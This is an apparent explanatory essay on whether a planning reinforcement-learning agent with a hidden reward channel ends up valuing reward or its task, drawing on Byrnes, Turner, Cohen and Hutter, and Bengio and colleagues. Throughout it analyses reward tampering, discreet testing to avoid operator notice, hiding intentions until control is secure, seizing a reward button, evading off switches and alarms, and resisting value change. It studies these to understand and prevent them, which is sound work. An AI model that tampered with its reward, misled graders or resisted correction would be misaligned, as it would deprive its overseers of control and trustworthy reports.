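# Would a Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agent with a Hidden Reward Channel Value Reward or the Task?

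## The question, the agent and the hidden reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts and the training process gives its behavior a numerical score, called the reward. A learning rule then uses the reward to change the agent so that behavior that scored well becomes more likely. The grader is the person or program that decides the reward, and the reward channel is the path through hardware and software that produces the reward and delivers it to the agent.

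An agent trained with reward does not necessarily end up wanting reward. An agent that earns reward for tidying rooms might come to care about tidy rooms, about rooms that look tidy to whoever is scoring, or about the score. In ordinary training these occur together, so the difference hardly shows. It starts to matter once the agent is capable enough to get one without the others. Researchers in AI safety disagree about which to expect, partly because they picture different agents and different ways of delivering the reward. The agent considered here plans ahead using a model of the world that it has learned, and it cannot see the grading.

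### An email graded out of sight

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, gave a good example in a 2025 dialogue and quoted it again in *Reward button alignment*, a post first published on 22 May that year. An AI agent writes an email and presses "send". With some probability, its operators then pause it, read the email and settle on a score. They then unpause the agent, and the score goes directly into its learning system as reward.

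The agent perceived nothing between pressing "send" and receiving the reward, such as a hand moving towards a button or a disapproving face. Byrnes compares the result to swallowing food when hungry, because sending a good email would simply feel satisfying.

Most of the post is about a different arrangement, in which the reward comes from a physical button on a wall and the operators want the agent to want it pressed. They let the agent watch the button on video, press it a few times, and then offer further presses in exchange for work. The video helps because the learning rule can easily link the reward to a visible event that reliably comes just before it. Telling the agent about the button would not be enough, much as people don't get addicted to a drug just by hearing about it. Byrnes calls this arrangement a terrible plan because a sufficiently capable agent would try to seize the button.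 He also considers hiding the button, but doesn't think that is a good plan either. Hiding it removes the most obvious thing for the agent to want and leaves open what the agent will want instead.

Suppose the email tells a customer that the company has corrected her bill. Doing the job properly means changing an entry in the accounts and then writing to her. The grader reads the email and may or may not look at the accounts.

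### What a model-based agent contains

"Model-based" covers a wide and blurry range of systems. In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes spells out the kind he has in mind. Its parts are separate things that programmers write into the source code, even if nobody can interpret what the parts contain after training:

- The world model predicts how the agent's surroundings, and the agent itself, will respond to its actions. In the example it would contain something like "if I change this entry, her next bill will be right". It learns from everything the agent observes, whether or not any reward arrives.
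- The reward predictor estimates the reward at the next step.
- The value function estimates the total future reward from a situation or a plan.
- The planner considers possible courses of action, uses the world model to work out where they lead, and picks the one that the learned estimates score highest.

The agent needs a reward predictor as well as a value function. When it imagines doing the email job, the value function gives 1 just before it presses "send", because a reward of 1 is still to come, and 0 just after, because the reward is now in the past. With only a value function, the agent couldn't tell whether this drop was a mistake in its estimates or a reward it should expect to collect on the way. With a reward predictor that gives 1 for the step of sending, it can tell that the drop is an expected reward. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has both parts for this sort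 of reason.

The agent also cannot query the real reward function about hypothetical cases. It learns what earns reward only by acting and receiving the reward. So when the planner compares "correct the bill, then write" with "just write", it relies only on the agent's current estimates, not on the score the grader would actually give.

Byrnes describes such an agent as running in a loop. The agent chooses a plan using its current world model and value function and carries it out, the learning rule adjusts the value function to fit the reward that followed, and the agent chooses again. He has in mind agents that keep learning for as long as they run, as people do, rather than systems that developers train once and then deploy unchanged. The agent's choices are hardest to predict in a situation unlike any it has been in, because the value function is extrapolating there and is corrected only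 after the agent has acted. If the action was irreversible, the correction may come too late to help.

A model-free agent has no built-in planner. It has a policy, a learned mapping from what it observes to what it does, and training uses reward to adjust that mapping. Some model-free methods also learn a value function, but they use it during training to judge how well an action turned out, not to search through imagined futures. Something like planning might still develop inside the policy network, but the programmers did not put it there and would have trouble locating it. Much of the best-known writing on whether agents want reward is about this kind of system. For instance, Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) has a note from September 2023 that restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly during training. Conclusions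 about those methods may well hold for agents with planners, but that needs a separate argument.

### How reward changes the value function

The usual learning rule for a value function is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts the estimate by the gap between predicted and actual reward. In its basic form:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the value of the situation the agent was in, r is the reward it then got, and s′ is the next situation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is what the agent got, plus what it can now expect, minus what it expected before.

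The email ends the job, so no further reward follows and V(s′) is 0. The update rule becomes V ← V + α(r − V). Suppose the agent's initial value for sending good emails is 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the grader gives each of three good emails a reward of 1.

| Email | Value before | Reward | Prediction error | Value after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
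| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

After n rewarded emails the value is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. If the grader mistakenly gives the fourth good email a reward of 0, the error is −0.875 and the value drops to 0.4375. With an unreliable grader, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the average reward that good emails receive.

In the table, the prediction error halves each time. The agent learns little more from a reward once it predicts that reward well. For the same reason, a new cue gains almost no value when an earlier cue already predicts the reward, an effect psychologists call blocking.

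The table lists "the value of sending a good email" as if the agent stored a separate number for it. A real agent's value function evaluates the world model's whole description of what is going on, and each update can change the value of many features of that description at once. The three emails were honest reports of corrected bills, but they also read like honest reports of corrected bills and were of a kind the grader likes. The 0.875 could belong to any of these descriptions or be spread across them. Credit assignment is the process that decides which thoughts, actions or concepts a reward strengthens, and we can't predict its result from the update rule for a single number.

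In an earlier essay, Byrnes imagines an agent whose behaviour comes entirely from its desires, and a little demon that can see the reward and edit those desires. If the agent had 10 points of desire for something and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon turns the desire down. But the demon doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, so it uses rules of thumb, such as adjusting the desire for whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

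The agent and the demon together maximize reward, but the agent alone pursues the desires it has at the moment. So "reinforcement learning maximizes reward" can fairly describe the whole training process without settling whether the planner inside is aiming at reward. Much confusion on this subject comes from failing to distinguish the claim about the training process from the claim about the planner.

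### What "hidden" can mean

A hidden reward channel is one whose workings the agent cannot observe before the reward takes effect. Several arrangements fit this definition, and they differ in how much the agent can find out.

The email example guarantees only that no cue precedes the reward, meaning that nothing the agent perceives before the score takes effect reveals what the score will be. The agent may still read its score a moment later, and it may know all about the operators and how they grade. If it notices on resuming that its clock has jumped forward by ten minutes, it can infer that someone has probably graded the email, but by then the update has already happened.

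The operators could go further and keep the reward out of the agent's observations altogether, by having the training code pass it to the learning rule but not to the world model. The agent would then never see a score, though it might still notice the effects, for example that it has become keener on sending a certain kind of email. But the reward predictor learns from the real rewards, so the agent contains a fairly good estimate of them, and a world model that covers the agent itself might come to represent that estimate.

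The channel would be hidden in a still stronger sense if the agent didn't know it existed. This might be true of a simple agent, or early in training. It looks hard to maintain for an agent that understands the world well, since such an agent could learn what reinforcement learning is and guess that it was trained that way. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on this ignorance. He assumes a capable agent will have a decent idea of where its rewards come from.

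In all three arrangements, the reward trains the value function. The update code reads the reward directly, so the calculation is the same whether or not the agent perceives the reward or knows it exists. After three rewarded emails, the value is 0.875 in every case. But hiding the reward changes which things can be credited for it. For example, if the agent never sees a hand reaching for a button, the sight of that hand cannot become attractive to it.

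### From the task to the reward signal

A chain of events connects the task to the reward number, and each event normally causes the next. The agent could come to value any of them. We can tell these possibilities apart by asking, for each event, what would satisfy an agent that valued only that event.

| What the agent values | In the email example | What would satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task done | The customer's bill is right | Correcting the bill, even if nobody ever notices |
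| Visible signs that it is done | The email reads as if the bill is right | A convincing email about an uncorrected bill |
| The grader's judgment | The grader thinks the work is good | Flattering or misleading the grader |
| The button press | The grader enters a high score | Forcing the grader's hand, or pressing the button itself |
| The reward signal | The number reaches the learning system | Writing the number in directly, with no grader and no button |

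As long as the chain holds, all five predict the reward about equally well, and three good emails would look the same whichever of the five the agent cared about. Only caring about the last would make wireheading attractive as an end in itself. Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. Caring about the last is also the clearest case of reward-seeking, the broader habit of choosing actions because of beliefs about what will be rewarded. An agent that cares about something else entirely might also seek reward, because it expects reward to help it get what it cares about.

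Byrnes insists that the button press and the reward signal are different, though they are adjacent in the chain and people often treat them as the same thing. He points out that eating when hungry leads to reward, but wanting to eat is not wanting reward. Likewise, an agent that wants someone to press a button does not thereby want reward. He wondered whether the name "reward button" had caused the confusion, and whether "big red button" would have been better.

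Suppose someone cuts the wire behind the button and the agent finds out. If its value estimate is high for the press itself, the agent will still want to press the button, at least for now. If it wants reward itself, it will lose interest in the button at once, without having to try it. Turner's essay uses a similar test to define a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

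The desire for a disconnected button wouldn't last, though. With the numbers used above, one unrewarded press lowers the button's value from 0.875 to 0.4375, and a second lowers it to about 0.22. Byrnes similarly describes an agent that gets interested in other red buttons, presses them, is disappointed, and soon learns that only the real one matters. So over many trials, an agent that wants the button and an agent that wants reward can end up behaving alike. But they differ in what they do before those trials, and a capable agent may need only one opportunity to do something irreversible.

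### The exchange that raised the question

The question arose in this form in the comments under *Reward button alignment*, where a reader was trying to reconcile Byrnes's post with Turner's essay. As the reader understood it, Turner describes a human rewarding a robot right after it puts trash in the can, which leads the robot to value putting trash away. The agent in Byrnes's post values the button press and does the work only to get it. Byrnes answered that Turner was probably thinking mostly of model-free methods, and that the two claims were compatible anyway. Turner was denying that every such agent must want the button pressed, while Byrnes was claiming that operators who want that result can get it with careful setup.

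The reader then asked what was wrong with the hidden version. By the time the agent discovered the button, it might already value the task and want to keep its values unchanged (goal preservation). But after discussing this with Google's chatbot Gemini, the reader doubted it and thought a standard model-based agent would probably maximize reward by default. To protect its values from change, an agent would need a model of those values and a preference for keeping them stable even if that meant less reward, and a standard agent would have neither.

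Byrnes was inclined to disagree, though he wasn't sure what "standard" meant. He thought that a model-based agent with fully general intelligence would almost certainly have both. He wrote that it probably wouldn't also want reward per se, but that this was complicated and he couldn't rule it out. He was answering about the visible button, with security good enough to keep the agent away from its own reward channel, so his answer doesn't carry over directly to the emails. With the emails, he expected a different problem, that the agent would come to value seeming to complete the task.

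## The view that a capable agent comes to value reward itself

The reader who questioned Byrnes suspected that an agent with a planner would maximize reward by default. This is true by definition of AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as a model of ideal intelligence. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* explains that AIXI spreads its belief over every computable environment and picks the actions that lead to high expected reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, unless its reward was something like a constant. But AIXI is uncomputable, and Turner doesn't think the agents people train get closer to it as they improve. So anyone who expects those agents to value reward needs an argument about how they learn.

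### Two models that fit the same past

The most developed argument comes from a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen then defended its assumptions one by one in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

Suppose the email agent has handled many bills and is working out where its reward comes from. It considers two hypotheses. Under the task model, the reward depends on how well the agent dealt with the customer's bill. Under the number model, the reward is whatever number ends up in the learning system. So far the graders have entered numbers that matched the work, so both models fit all the data. Their predictions differ only for cases where the number doesn't match the work, as could happen if the agent entered a number itself.

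The paper argues that an agent that plans for reward has a reason to find out which model of reward is right. It would discover that the number model is right, because the learning system reads the number. Its best plan from then on would be to take control of the numbers and make sure nobody takes that control back, which the paper concludes would lead it to kill everyone.

To see when the test is worth running, suppose the agent has 100 emails left and honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 per email. The agent thinks the number model has only a 5% chance of being right. If the agent enters the number itself, it earns 1 per email if the number model is right and nothing if the task model is right.

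- Honest work throughout earns 80, whichever model is right.
- Trying the number once earns 79.2 if the task model is right, since the agent loses one email's reward and goes back to work. It earns 100 if the number model is right.

The expected total for trying is 0.95 × 79.2 + 0.05 × 100 = 80.24, so the agent should try. With only ten emails left, trying would earn 7.34 on average against 8 for honest work. A long future can make even an unlikely hypothesis worth testing. (The sums leave out the risk that the operators notice, which gives a capable agent a reason to test discreetly.)

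The paper rests on six assumptions, and hiding the reward affects them very unevenly.

| Assumption | Effect of hiding the reward |
| --- | --- |
| The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do | Small, if the agent knows how developers train such systems |
| It understands what learning is worth and what it costs, and acts accordingly | None directly |
| It has no large built-in bias against the number model | Some weakening, because its observations contain less evidence of the number |
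| Experiments that tell the two models apart are possible and cheap | Severe weakening, if the agent never sees its reward |
| If no conceivable theoretical argument rules a feat out, an agent with enough options can probably manage it | None, though tampering may become harder in practice |
| An advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent when winning is possible | None |

Hiding the reward weakens the assumption about experiments more than the others, but only if the training code keeps the score out of the agent's observations. If the agent can read its score a moment after the operators unpause it, the experiment works as before. If it never observes the score, it can enter a 1 but can't see whether the 1 counted. It then has to choose between working and tampering for all 100 emails without learning which model is right. At 5% confidence in the number model, tampering throughout has an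 expected total of 5, compared with 80 for honest work. The agent would need to be more than 80% sure of the number model before tampering had the higher expected total.

The agent might well be that sure. If it has read about reinforcement learning or seen its own training code, it already has good reason to believe the number model without running an experiment. It might also get indirect evidence by noticing afterwards that it had become keener on entering numbers. Hiding the reward therefore removes the easiest way to reach the conclusion but leaves others.

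Cohen concedes that the assumption about bias can fail. If an agent has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler model than one containing the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. But he expects that most valuable agents will deal with the real world, and that developers will start them with world models that already cover it. In estimates he deliberately skewed towards optimism, he gave a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of the very advanced agents that incautious developers run, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90% of them.

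The most serious objection concerns a premise that the arithmetic above took for granted, namely that the agent plans for reward at all. An agent that simply wants bills to be right has no reason to care which model of reward is true. Cohen answers with a different task. Imagine dropping an agent into one unfamiliar video game after another and letting it play each game 50 times. To do well, it has to try things early on, see what scores, and then do more of that. His opponents replied that people manage this by starting with ideas about what counts as success and updating them. Cohen thinks that "find out what causes success and do it" is the same strategy as "find out what causes reward and do it" when reward is the measure of success. An agent that has found the strategy useful in games would then consider it elsewhere. (He attributes people's lack of interest in maximizing dopamine to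 innate instincts.)

This argument is good for agents that see their scores. It is much weaker for an agent with a hidden reward, which can't use its scores to play the games, so training can't favour it for doing so. Even an agent that sees its scores might treat them only as evidence of what a particular game requires. That distinction offers limited safety, though, because an agent that wants reward for some further purpose still gains by learning where reward comes from. The two-models argument establishes only how an uncertain agent behaves once it plans for reward.

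### From rewarded acts to the memory cell

The agent might also arrive at tampering by reasoning alone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, contrast a simple agent, which links reward to acts that satisfy people's requests, with one that understands reinforcement learning and its own computer. The second agent can see that each of its past successes led to a high value being written to a particular memory location. If it ever gets access to that location, it can have the maximum reward at every step, even when nobody has set it a task. It doesn't need to have tampered during training, because it can reinterpret its old rewards later. Bengio and colleagues call this the uniquely correct way for the agent to generalize.

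Bengio and colleagues compare the agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the cub is a grizzly and realizes how strong it is, it can take the fish out of the trainer's hand. An agent would have reason to be more patient than a bear, since operators who caught it tampering could switch it off. It would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for staying in control. They also point to earlier experiments in which models showed weak forms of reward tampering, in scenarios that researchers had engineered to elicit it.

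Hiding the reward does little against this argument. The email agent doesn't have to see a score to infer that someone stores one.

High reward is "correct" only as a prediction of what happens if the agent writes a high number into memory. The agent could make that prediction without wanting to carry out the plan. Bengio and colleagues describe the agent at the crucial step as reward-motivated, and such an agent would want to. But an agent that wants correct bills could understand everything about the memory location and regard it as merely a fact about its computer.

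The bear example also supports this view less than it seems to. The bear wanted fish all along and still wants fish when it grabs them. It can see and smell the fish just before the reward arrives in its brain, so the fish correspond to Byrnes's big red button rather than to the reward signal. The hidden channel would be more like a trainer sedating the cub after every trick and feeding it through a tube. That cub might become very fond of tricks, but it would have no fish to grab.

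In a model-based agent, though, predicting reward could be close to wanting it, because the planner follows the learned estimates. If the reward predictor can draw on everything in the world model, it may give the tampering plan a high score the first time the planner considers it. If it works more by association, it will score the plan by how much it resembles past work, and writing to a memory cell doesn't much resemble answering a customer. So it matters a lot whether the predictor generalizes by reasoning or by resemblance, and a model-based agent could have either kind of predictor.

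### What full exploration would teach

The convergence argument relies on extensive experience rather than clever generalization. In small problems, where the agent can store a separate estimate for each action in each situation, textbook proofs show that the estimates converge on the true expected reward. This requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation and its learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace. If tampering yields the most reward, such an agent eventually learns this and tampers. Extended to capable agents, the argument is that enough experience makes the value function a perfect predictor of reward, and that an agent acting on such a predictor wants only reward.

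Value iteration, a standard method for problems like these, shows how a distant reward can come to govern present choices. It repeats the update

V(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

where a is an action available in situation s, and s′ is the situation it leads to. Suppose that from one place in the environment the agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, being there is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A situation twenty steps away is worth 0.99²⁰ × 100, or about 82. If honest work earns 1 every ten steps, it is worth at most about 10.5. Once the high value has spread back to where the agent is, the agent will leave its emails and set off.

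Turner replies that real agents never meet the conditions. If they did, he points out, a learning algorithm could force anyone to become a drug addict. Even if the drug were on the other side of the world, the updates would carry its high value back, step by step, until the person travelled to it. But people can decline to try the drug, and then their brains never receive the reward that the updates would have spread. An agent that insisted on trying everything at least once would quickly destroy itself. So a proof that assumes the agent tries everything is very weak evidence about an agent that chooses what to try.

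This reply is somewhat weaker for an agent that plans, because such an agent can consider outcomes it has never experienced. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. He argues that with enough search, it would find the best move even where its neural network misjudges the positions in between. Go programs of this type became known for giving up territory when they were ahead, because they were rewarded for winning regardless of the margin.

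This seems right about Go, where a search can run to the end of the game and the rules determine who won. But the email agent's search ends in imagined outcomes that only its own learned estimates can score. If those estimates put a low value on tampering, searching longer won't correct them.

Another problem with the last step, from predicting reward perfectly to wanting it, is that an agent can be optimal for reward without aiming at it. Suppose a robot earns reward for recharging batteries and does so as well as possible. Its value estimates may match its reward exactly in every situation it meets, yet a desire for charged batteries would explain everything it does. Byrnes expects this kind of desire by default, for noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before the reward.

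The battery reply works only for experience in which charging and reward go together. If the robot's experience includes situations where it can get more reward by tampering than by charging, then a robot that only wants charged batteries no longer does as well as possible, and full convergence would train that preference away. Turner addresses those situations by denying that the agent will explore them. Together the two replies are enough to block the general conclusion, but an agent could still stumble on tampering early, before it cares about much else, and get the experience that the argument requires.

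Rejecting the convergence argument doesn't make Byrnes an optimist. In *Self-dialogue* (2025), the dialogue containing the email example, he concludes that behaviorist reward functions do lead to scheming in artificial general intelligence. (That is his term for reward functions that depend only on outward behavior and the state of the world, and not on the agent's thoughts.)

### A reward-tracker inside the network

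Gwern argues separately that even the model-free methods Turner's essay covers can produce a network that does its own planning and pursues reward, although the training code does neither.

His example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two arms, only one of which gives reward. A simple network receives no input and outputs only "left" or "right". If it is trained while the left arm gives reward, it learns to choose left. If training then stops and the arms are swapped, the network goes on choosing left indefinitely. If training resumes, the network has to unlearn the habit gradually, and it will be about as slow after the next swap.

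Now suppose we train a recurrent network, which has a memory, on the same problem with swaps included, and feed it the history of its rewards. We then freeze its weights and swap the arms again. The network picks the wrong arm a few times, say five, and then abruptly switches to the good one. Since its weights are frozen, the switch comes from a procedure it learned during training for working out from its recent rewards which arm is good.

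A simple calculation shows why a network might switch arms after about five failures. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. A failure is then four times as likely if the arms have swapped as if they haven't. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 1000, five failures in a row multiply them by 4⁵ = 1024 and make a swap slightly more likely than not. After four failures the odds are still only about 1 to 4. A network that switches after the fifth failure is therefore acting as a good statistician would if the goal were to get reward.

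The example shows that a trained network can pursue reward even when its training method has no planner that does. It is less clear that the recurrent network *values* reward. The only reason to choose either arm is its payout, so an agent that wants to pull the good arm and one that wants the payout make the same choices. Gwern also allows for the reverse case, in which training replaces a planner with a habit that does the same job with less computation.

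The recurrent network can switch only because it receives its rewards as inputs. If those inputs were removed and the weights stayed frozen, the network would have no information about the swap. An email agent that never sees its scores likewise can't learn to respond to them in the way the bandit network does.

But other inputs can also carry information about reward. Gwern notes that if an input showed which arm was being rewarded, the network would learn to use it and could switch arms without a single failure. For the email agent, such an input would be a copy of the graders' instructions. If those changed from "check the accounts" to "check the tone", an agent trained through many such changes could adjust at once without ever having seen a score, and doing so would already be reward-seeking.

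The agent's own weights are another possible trace of past rewards, because the reward changes them even when it is hidden. Gwern speculates that a large enough network, trained continually through enough swaps, could in principle learn to use those changes as a record. This would apply only to agents that keep learning.

### What would prevent it

If Cohen is right, avoiding the outcome requires an agent that violates at least one of the six assumptions. Making the agent care only about the near future makes experiments less worthwhile, as the ten-email case showed. An agent that has stopped learning can't experiment usefully. Another of his designs confines the agent and its human operator together for the length of a task, with tripwires that end the task if anything threatens to break the confinement. He thinks one could hope to prove that an agent confined this way can't interfere with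 its reward. Cohen also sees promise in keeping an agent's behavior close to an imitation of human behavior, though he worries that this would limit what the agent can do.

Cohen has little faith in adding safeguards to an agent that otherwise satisfies the assumptions. An off switch fails if the agent has already launched a helper program that keeps running without it. An alarm can fail too. Suppose the operators never give a reward above 0.9. A predicted reward of 1 is then strong evidence that the agent expects to seize the channel. If the agent has a separate reward predictor, the operators could check it for such predictions and shut the agent down in time. But if they train the agent not to set off the alarm, it has a reason to take as much reward as it can without doing so. Cohen also rejects the proposal to have agents optimize their current reward function, at least in a world that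 nobody can model in advance.

The remedy with the most theory behind it is pessimism. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its world models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a fraction β of its belief. It then judges every plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts:

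π = argmax over plans of ( min over the retained models ν of V_ν(plan) )

Here V_ν(plan) is the expected discounted reward of the plan if model ν is true.

When the agent has 100 emails left, honest work earns 80 under both models. Tampering with the number once as an experiment earns 79.2 under the task model and 100 under the number model. Its worst case of 79.2 is below 80, so the pessimist declines the experiment, though the ordinary agent would run it. This result depends on the task model staying in the set. If the agent were 99% sure of the number model and β were 0.95, it would keep only the number model and start tampering, so β has to be very close to 1.

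An agent like this would hardly ever try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who could be a person. The agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its belief in each, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero.

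Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, consider a doomsday model that agrees with the true one until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No evidence can count against the doomsday model relative to the true one while the event hasn't happened. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

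1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the agent's initial belief in the doomsday model. If w is one in a thousand, a β of 0.9999 gives a guarantee of at least 90%, while a β of 0.999 guarantees nothing. The theorem covers only events that the agent's class of models is rich enough to detect, but the developers don't have to define the event, or even think of it. If no agent or mentor has ever entered its own score, entering its own score is an event of this kind.

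This agent can be run as defined only with a very simple class of world models, and Cohen and Hutter don't offer a practical algorithm for a powerful one. They also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent receives its reward as an input at every step, so a version for a hidden reward channel would need another way to learn which models of reward to keep. The pessimistic agent still plans for reward, and it leaves the reward channel alone because some model it can't dismiss predicts that touching it would end badly.

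## The view that the agent comes to value the task and protects that value

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent wants reward and holds back out of caution. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the idea that an agent would mainly want reward. Turner thinks a reward is better understood as something that changes the agent, and that what the agent ends up wanting depends on those changes. Designers often treat a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is instead, which makes it natural to expect a capable agent to pursue the outcomes with the highest numbers.

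Turner counts an agent as a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. This test concerns only behavior, so an agent could pass it without having a concept of reward or a procedure that searches for reward. An agent that mildly likes reward but has stronger desires would not pass, and Turner expects capable agents to be like that.

In a footnote that counts slightly against his own view, he guesses that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. He adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, so this isn't a clean counterexample. But it suggests that wanting a thing is often mixed with wanting what it brings.

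### What a reward strengthens

In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a trash can. Turner calls the button a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant that anyone would want.

Just before a press, the robot recognizes a piece of trash, reaches for it and carries it to the can. The press triggers credit assignment, which strengthens the computations that produced those actions. One of these might be a rule like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". After many presses, the robot seeks out trash in a wide range of situations. Eventually it learns how the button works and considers pressing it. It correctly predicts that this would lead it to press the button more in future. But no press has ever strengthened a tendency to choose plans because they lead to presses, so the prediction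 doesn't motivate the robot to press the button.

Something similar can happen in the value function of an agent that plans. Suppose the value function is a weighted sum over the concepts in the agent's world model:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here xᵢ is 1 when the agent is thinking about concept i and 0 when it isn't. TD learning changes each weight by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αδxᵢ

where α is the learning rate and δ is the prediction error. If the agent never thinks about reward while it works, the x for reward is 0 at every update, and its weight stays where it started however much reward arrives.

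Turner revised the essay in November 2022 to say that reward can do more in a neural network than strengthen computations the agent already has. For instance, an agent that already runs from wolves and then meets a frightening bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. A desire for reward might similarly develop from related concepts, though Turner thinks updates more easily follow the agent's existing lines of thought.

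The mechanism favors whatever the agent was thinking about, which can be something other than the task. If you eat pizza while thinking about how it will activate your reward circuitry, credit assignment will strengthen that thought, and Turner agrees that such updates would eventually lead towards wireheading. In 2022 he saw no reason to expect thoughts like this early in training. He asked why we shouldn't also expect a robot that works in a blue room to put trash away because the wall will then be blue.

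I think → this comparison is too quick.

An agent that predicts its surroundings has more reason to represent the reward than the wall's color, because the robot's actions affect the reward but not the color. A model-based agent even has a reward predictor from the start. But that predictor is a separate part that outputs a number, and it doesn't give the world model a concept of reward that the value function could attach value to. Hiding the reward channel strengthens Turner's argument on this point, because an agent that never perceives its reward has less reason to form the concept early.

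### Why the robot would leave the button alone

So far the robot merely lacks a reason to press the button. Turner also gives it a reason not to, which is the goal-preservation argument:

1. The robot already chooses between plans mostly by how much trash they put in the can.
2. It understands that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press the button.
3. It foresees that it would end up caring about the button and neglecting the trash.
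4. It judges that future by what it wants now, not by what it would want then.
5. By its present values that future is worse, so it doesn't press.

Suppose the robot expects to put away 1,000 more pieces of trash, but only 50 if it becomes hooked on the button. It compares those two numbers and ignores the reward it would get from pressing the button.

An agent with almost any goal, not just collecting trash, has a reason to keep that goal, and Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, doesn't want to stop caring about them. But an agent would have the same reason to protect a goal that nobody intended, including a desire for reward if that had grown strong first. So this argument explains how a value might last, and the claim that the agent will value the task has to rest on the account of reinforcement.

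Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the robot would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change its values. He classes this as seeking power rather than reward, but the operators would lose control of the button in either case.

### Whether it extends to agents that plan

Turner later limited the essay to model-free methods, but he wrote in it that he had considered a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons applied to them too, though the design would affect which values grow. In a footnote, he makes an exception for AIXI, but he doesn't expect reward optimization from a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of moves, with a trained neural network to score the resulting positions. He guesses that the key factor is how much of the agent's computation consists of search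 while it runs.

The email agent resembles the tree-search program more than AIXI, since its planner relies on learned estimates. But the amount of search can't be all that matters, because more search doesn't change what those estimates favor.

Seth Herd, who has researched dopamine and human decision-making, disagrees with Turner in an answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. He thinks Turner's conclusion fails for the agents most worth worrying about, because those agents will plan. People plan when a decision is important, and Herd thinks they do optimize for reward, though badly. On his account, someone might refuse a machine offering a perfect simulated life because they imagine abandoning their family so vividly, and predict so much unhappiness from it, that this outweighs everything else. He thinks a more rational person would add up the predicted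 rewards more accurately and be more likely to get in.

This example fits Turner's account about as well as Herd's. The person refuses because abandoning their family seems terrible now, whatever they would feel once inside, which is what we should expect if people score plans by what the plans involve. Herd must also claim that greater intelligence would correct this. Greater intelligence would improve the person's forecasts of reward, but it isn't clear that it would make them care more about those forecasts.

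### Training on many tasks

The trash robot has one task, but a capable agent will probably train on a great many. Turner himself noticed that this is a difficulty, because thoughts about trash or mazes help only in tasks that involve them, while the thought "this will earn reward" could come up in every task and gain strength each time.

The weighted sum from earlier shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an agent does five different tasks once each, earns a reward of 1 every time, and has a learning rate of 0.5. In each task it thinks about reward and about one concept specific to that task. All the weights start at 0.

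| Task | Predicted reward | Prediction error | New weight of the task's own concept | New weight of the reward concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.969 |

By the fifth task, the reward concept blocks almost all learning about the task itself.

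Turner replies that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one of the values that would lead an agent to do them. This seems right, since every number in the table stays the same if we replace the reward concept with "do what I was asked". But the view now predicts that the agent comes to value something general rather than trash or bills in particular, and there are several candidates for what that is.

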